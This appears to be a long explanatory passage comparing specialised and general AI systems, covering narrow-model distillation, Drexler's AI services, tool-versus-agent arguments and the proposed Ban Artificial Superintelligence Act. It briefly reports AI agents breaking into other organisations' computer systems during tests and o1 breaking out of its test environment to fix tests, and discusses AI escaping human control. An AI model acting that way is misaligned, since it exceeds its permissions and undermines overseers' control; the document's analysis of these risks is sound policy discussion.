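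The probable reason is that the first group could solve the hard task in stages, working out the answer for each set of four and then combining the four answers. If valuable real-world skills also rest on simpler ones, training a broad system first may be the quickest way to get a strong narrow one. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", though, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a vast range of text.

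They then compared ways of making a narrow model from a broad one. They started with a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits and made smaller networks that had to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning, which removes parts of the large network and briefly retrains the rest, needed less data than distillation and produced smaller networks. Similarly, when they specialised a small language model in Python code, pruning a model with about a billion weights was more efficient than distilling a larger one into a new network or training from scratch.

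A narrowed model may keep more abilities than its makers intended. In the language model, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests it has no separate "Python section". In some of the networks trained on strings of zeros and ones, a little retraining restored part of a skill that pruning was meant to remove, though an additional training penalty prevented this. The team did not test whether the pruned language and digit models had lost their other abilities.

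How far this can go depends on what a general model has learned. If its ability is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to move the few they need into a small network. If it comes from one unified method, it may be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. The experiments cannot show which is true, and their only images were of handwritten digits.

The routes are also merging from the other direction in medical imaging. *Med-RADIO* (2026) describes one network distilled from several medical ones. With its weights frozen and only a small final part trained for each task, it matched or beat the best specialised network on four of five types of image. The exception was tissue slides, where Astra fell far short. *Super-Generalist* (2026) instead adds specialised models to a general medical one. In diagnosing disease from CT scans, the best general model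 had an average AUROC of 84.9 out of 100, and the combinations reached 85.8 to 86.7.

### Agents that do the engineering

A coding agent is a general model that writes programs, runs them and corrects its own mistakes. It can do most of the steps in building a bracket classifier this way, including downloading a pretrained network, replacing its last layer, writing the training program and comparing thresholds. In the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, general models produced some of their depth maps by writing and running code.

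Even when the first cost study assumed free data and computing, the fixed cost of engineering kept automation out of small firms. In the bakery example, where checking by five bakers costs $14,000 a year, a full project breaks even at about 219 bakers. If agents cut the engineering cost by 90%, the project would break even at about 22 bakers, and if they cut it by 99%, a bakery with three bakers could justify it.

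Nobody has yet measured savings of that size in vision projects, and some of the work is not programming. Checking 10,000 brackets to find enough cracked ones for a test would still take an inspector a month at one minute each, however quickly an agent writes the software. Only a small share of American pay goes to visual work, and cheaper engineering cannot raise that share.

A firm could combine these methods by sending its pictures to a general model at first, keeping the pictures and the answers, and having an agent train a small network once there were enough pictures to justify it. That network would be a specialised system in every sense used so far. But if general models then disappeared, the firm would still have its classifier but would lose the cheap way of making the next one.

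### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler anticipated much of this arrangement before general language models became useful. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. He proposed to look at what AI systems do and how people produce them. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems are useful because they provide services, such as translating a text or reading a scan. Each service has a bounded task.
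2. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, including gathering data, designing networks and testing them. AI services can take over these tasks one at a time.
3. Better development services produce better services of every kind, including better development services. Progress can therefore speed up without any single system rewriting itself.
4. One of the services is the development of new services. When somebody needs a task done that no existing system can do, this service builds a system for it.
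5. The collection as a whole can then do, or learn to do, almost anything. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services" and regards it as a form of general intelligence, in which agents are one type of product.

The fourth step is the important one for the bracket factory. When rust first appears on the parts, the factory's old classifier has no category for it. In Drexler's model, the factory asks the development service for a system that recognises rust, and people decide whether to use it. The systems together can therefore take on new tasks, even though each one remains narrow.

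In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler judged that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had surprised him. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a focused role through fine-tuning or instructions. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and seemed likely to be developed. But he still saw no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a structured system with many bounded parts.

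The development service raises the most serious objection for anyone who hopes to avoid general-purpose models. To build a system for any task on request, it has to understand the request, know something about every field and judge whether the result works. The nearest thing to such a service today is a general-purpose model with coding tools. Drexler would not regard this as a refutation, since he equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. But this means that his account supports a world of specialised products better than a world without general models.

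A second objection is that broad training may work better. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any particular domain today are general, and their experiment with zeros and ones suggests one reason. Tissue slides, satellite images and 3D reconstruction are exceptions for now.

Competition is a third difficulty. A company that lets one agent run a project from start to finish may move faster than one that passes the work between many services with people in charge. Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor AI development from outside the central process without slowing it much. The technical argument doesn't show whether companies will have enough incentive to do this. A world of services is also not automatically safe, and Drexler's own list of dangers includes services that help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

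### Discoveries by general agents

Specialised systems had their best claim to be indispensable in scientific discovery, and general models have now entered that field too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its general model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, roughly 20,000 hours of agent time. It said they had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody had trained a separate network for the purpose. In early October the new system's function was still unknown.

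Credit for the discovery is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would help show how much of the discovery was the agents' own. Without one, the case is good evidence that general agents can search scientific data on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they can decide without help what is worth looking for.

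A general agent that needs the shape of a protein would also do better to run AlphaFold than to reason out the answer itself. The same holds for images. Rasheed and colleagues found that general models became substantially better at locating objects in satellite images when they could call on a dedicated model, and that depth-estimating networks helped them compare distances. They suggest that general models should interpret requests and plan the work, while specialised ones measure, reconstruct and make fine distinctions in rare expert fields.

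This division of labour keeps specialised networks in use, but in a smaller role than the original claim gave them. The general model would choose which network to run and assess whether the result is reliable. Rasheed and colleagues identify checking the output as a central difficulty. In biology, this usually requires an experiment, as it does for the enzyme system that the agents found.

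## Could a society choose specialised systems and forgo general ones?

General models are convenient and cheap for small tasks, so a society that wanted to rely on specialised systems would probably need rules to do so. The case for such rules is that it could keep most of the benefits of AI and avoid the worst dangers by building specialised systems and holding back general ones. Reading scans or predicting protein shapes takes ability in one domain, while a system would need to pursue goals across many domains to escape human control.

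The idea of choosing specialised systems over general ones predates chatbots. Under the original test, a system is specialised if engineers would have to redesign it to work in another domain. The chess computer Deep Blue would never learn to sort mail, however often somebody demonstrated the job, whereas an average person can learn to be a cook or a driver. Most recent proposals define specialised systems differently.

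### What the proposals would allow and forbid

Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that governments should close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He compares the limits he wants with those on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. Companies could still build AI for medicine, research and consumer products below the limits, and a large AI hardware industry would remain. Aguirre would also leave open the option of going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a worldwide discussion.

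Aguirre's restriction would still allow chatbots that draft contracts and general models that interpret photographs, because it would limit the general ability of AI to roughly the human level.

Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the institute and one of the three researchers behind the experiments on making narrow AI from broad AI, campaigns for what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach particular goals. He would hold back AGI until its makers could show that they can control it. Because the criterion is again control, a fairly broad system could be allowed.

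The third proposal comes from Microsoft, which is itself trying to build very powerful AI. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs the company's AI division, calls for "domain-specific superintelligence" that stays permanently subordinate to humanity, with medicine as one of its main fields. He rejects building a system that could improve itself endlessly and escape human control to pursue whatever goals it arrived at. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

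This is one company's promise, and the company could drop it. The promise also does not require narrow systems. Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI that remains controllable and serves humanity, and a very broad system could fit that description. Microsoft's own medical diagnostic program, announced in June 2025, works by directing general language models through a patient's case.

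These proposals would stop AI that is broad, very capable and free to act, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up general-purpose models altogether.

### Why a bracket classifier cannot run away

A specialised vision system is easy to control because it can do so little. The classifier in a bracket factory outputs only two probabilities, so it cannot send an email or run a program. It keeps no memory from one picture to the next, so it cannot carry out a plan. It was trained only to match labels on single pictures, so nothing in training taught it to avoid being switched off.

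Supporters of a ban point to incidents in 2026 in which general agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). These agents could write and run code and work towards a goal over many steps.

Breadth and freedom to act are separate properties, though, and a specialised system can have a good deal of the second.

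| | Gives answers that a person acts on | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| One task or a few | Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram | A camera and air jet that reject brackets; a driverless taxi |
| Many tasks | A chatbot that answers questions | An agent that browses the web and runs programs |

A driverless taxi makes thousands of decisions on each trip, and some can be wrong, as when some of Waymo's taxis drove into a closed construction area. But even when it makes mistakes, a taxi can only steer, brake and accelerate, so people know in advance what kinds of harm to guard against. Nobody can list in advance the kinds of harm that an agent with internet access could cause.

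The remaining risks come from the systems' owners and from mistakes. A system that always obeys does not protect people from a government that wants to watch its opponents or an army that wants drones to choose targets. In the Chinese evidence on face recognition and protest, the software worked as its buyers intended.

Mistakes can also go unnoticed, because a failing classifier still gives answers. The X-ray network at Stanford gave one for every image while missing nearly all cases of fluid in the lungs. Sharing makes this worse, because a flaw in a system used by thousands of hospitals would affect all of them at once. Choosing specialised systems therefore removes the danger of an AI that pursues its own goals but leaves most of the other dangers unchanged.

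### The pull towards agents

The standard objection to AI that only advises is that it would lose out to AI that acts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern considers a rule under which AI only classifies or predicts, while people approve and carry out every action. He thinks agents would outcompete such tools for two reasons.

One advantage of agents is that they are better at acting than systems that only give advice. A navigation app suggests a route, but a driverless car takes the passenger there, and the passenger can sleep on the way. On a line that photographs a bracket every second, nobody could approve each rejection, so factories let the system automatically trigger the air jet that removes faulty brackets.

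An agent is also better at learning, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a factory has 100,000 unlabelled pictures and can pay for labels on 1,000. A tool learns from whichever pictures people select. An agent could look for the ones it finds hardest to classify, ask for those labels and decide when more training would waste money. The agent would probably end up more accurate for the same price.

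*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that developers cannot simply choose to make a docile tool. It argues that training that makes a system more effective also tends to make it more driven, and that customers pay for that drive. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a language model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

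This evidence comes from general language models. Training a bracket classifier for longer makes it better at classifying brackets, and nobody has reported one gaining other abilities. Gwern argues in favour of systems that act, but specialised systems can act too, so his argument is a strong objection to tool AI in the strict sense and a weaker one to specialised AI.

Defenders of tools can also reply that much of what a large network can do comes from learning to predict fixed data, so developers could add a thin layer that acts and tightly limit what it may do. Trading software already works like this. It places orders faster than anyone could approve them but can do little else. Drexler's bounded services rest on a similar idea.

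The remaining objection is about enforcement. If a country bans companies from building broad agents, none of them loses customers to a domestic rival that builds one, but foreign rivals can still pull ahead. Aguirre thinks his limits need less international cooperation than people expect, but the slow talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. The American government is also unwilling for now. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that his country would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

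### Would the benefits survive?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank in Washington, opposes a ban, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research and lower costs for families.

AI systems can become more capable without becoming broader. The Swedish breast-screening trial, the fly brain map and AlphaFold all relied on specialised systems, so a ban on general ones would not have affected them. A society could forgo general models and lose little on the large, repetitive tasks where computer vision has its best record.

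Without general systems, small and irregular tasks, such as a small bakery's check for spoiled fruit, would often not be automated, because they seldom justify a system of their own. Specialised systems would also cost more to build without help from general models, so there would be fewer of them.

Aguirre argues that waiting is reversible, because a society that stops developing general AI now can resume later, while one that loses control of its AI may never regain it. But waiting is not reversible for patients who die before a treatment arrives. Specialised systems narrow this disagreement, because the more medicine they can deliver by themselves, the less patients lose from a pause on general AI. They don't settle it, because their clearest medical success so far is in screening, and they have yet to show that they can deliver new drugs.

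### Where the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act draws the line

American legislators have tried to write a line of this kind into law. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day. Both bills are in committee. Some employees of leading AI companies support them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

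The sponsors have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, limits the term to AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". A model that equalled good professionals in law, programming and medicine might have met the first definition, but to meet the second it would have to outperform people in most domains. A network that only reads X-rays meets neither definition, even if it does so better than any radiologist.

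The Act also counts a system as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity. This test does not require breadth, and Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it could cover a narrow model that designs pathogens. That reading is doubtful. According to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill refers to a system able to plan the destruction and carry it out, and a network that only proposes molecules can do neither.

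Such a network is more likely to fall under another clause. The Act would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that the bill prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, and Casar lists the capacity to develop biochemical weapons among the dangers the bill would halt. This is awkward for drug research, because software that predicts how tightly a compound will bind to a protein works the same way whether the compound is a medicine or a poison. Isomorphic Labs' software could be legal or illegal depending on how a court interpreted "capacity".

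The clause may already apply to general models. The first characteristic on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' own release credits today's models with automating such research. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* predicts that the Act would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both can be right, because a weak chatbot may have none of the six characteristics, but Reason's reading is more convincing for the leading models.

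The third line concerns computation. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set safety rules. A rough calculation shows how far most vision systems are below that. A vision transformer performs about two operations per weight for each patch of a picture, and training takes about three times as much computation as giving an answer, so

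$$C \approx 6\,M\,p\,T$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *M* the number of weights, *p* the number of patches in a picture and *T* the number of pictures processed in training. For the medium-sized system of Li and colleagues, with 5 million weights, 196 patches and a million pictures, *C* is about 6 × 10¹⁵. That is less than a billionth of the threshold. A network with 7 billion weights, the size of the largest DINOv3, would have to process more than a trillion pictures of that size to reach it.

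| Provision | Bracket classifier | Drug-design network | Leading general model that writes and runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Legal | Legal, on the likelier reading | Legal until it exceeds people in most domains |
| Ban on precursor characteristics | Legal | Doubtful | Probably illegal |
| Pause at 10²⁵ operations | Unaffected | Unaffected unless training was enormous | Affected if training reached the threshold |

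None of the three provisions would therefore restrict ordinary vision systems. The difficult cases are specialised systems built from general ones. During the pause, nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system. Waymo used Google's Gemini to train the network that interprets unusual scenes. If Gemini is above the threshold, similar work would have to stop, even though the result only helps to drive a car. The Act could thus delay some narrow products while still allowing a small, general chatbot.

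A line based on generality would avoid that result but would be hard to apply. SAM 3 does one family of tasks, yet it can outline almost anything a user names. A general model fine-tuned to inspect welds is narrow in use but may still be able to write programs. Michaud and colleagues also found that a little retraining can restore part of a skill engineers meant to remove. The phrase about easy modification in the September 3 summary seems to address this problem, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to find out what a model could do after changes nobody had made yet. Computation is much easier to measure, but it does not show whether a model is general.

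Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" to ban AI that designs and builds better AI, and he thinks it might attract Republican votes. Such a ban would not affect cameras, scanners or protein predictors. But it would need to define building AI carefully, because a coding agent that trains a classifier for a bracket factory is also an AI system that makes another one.
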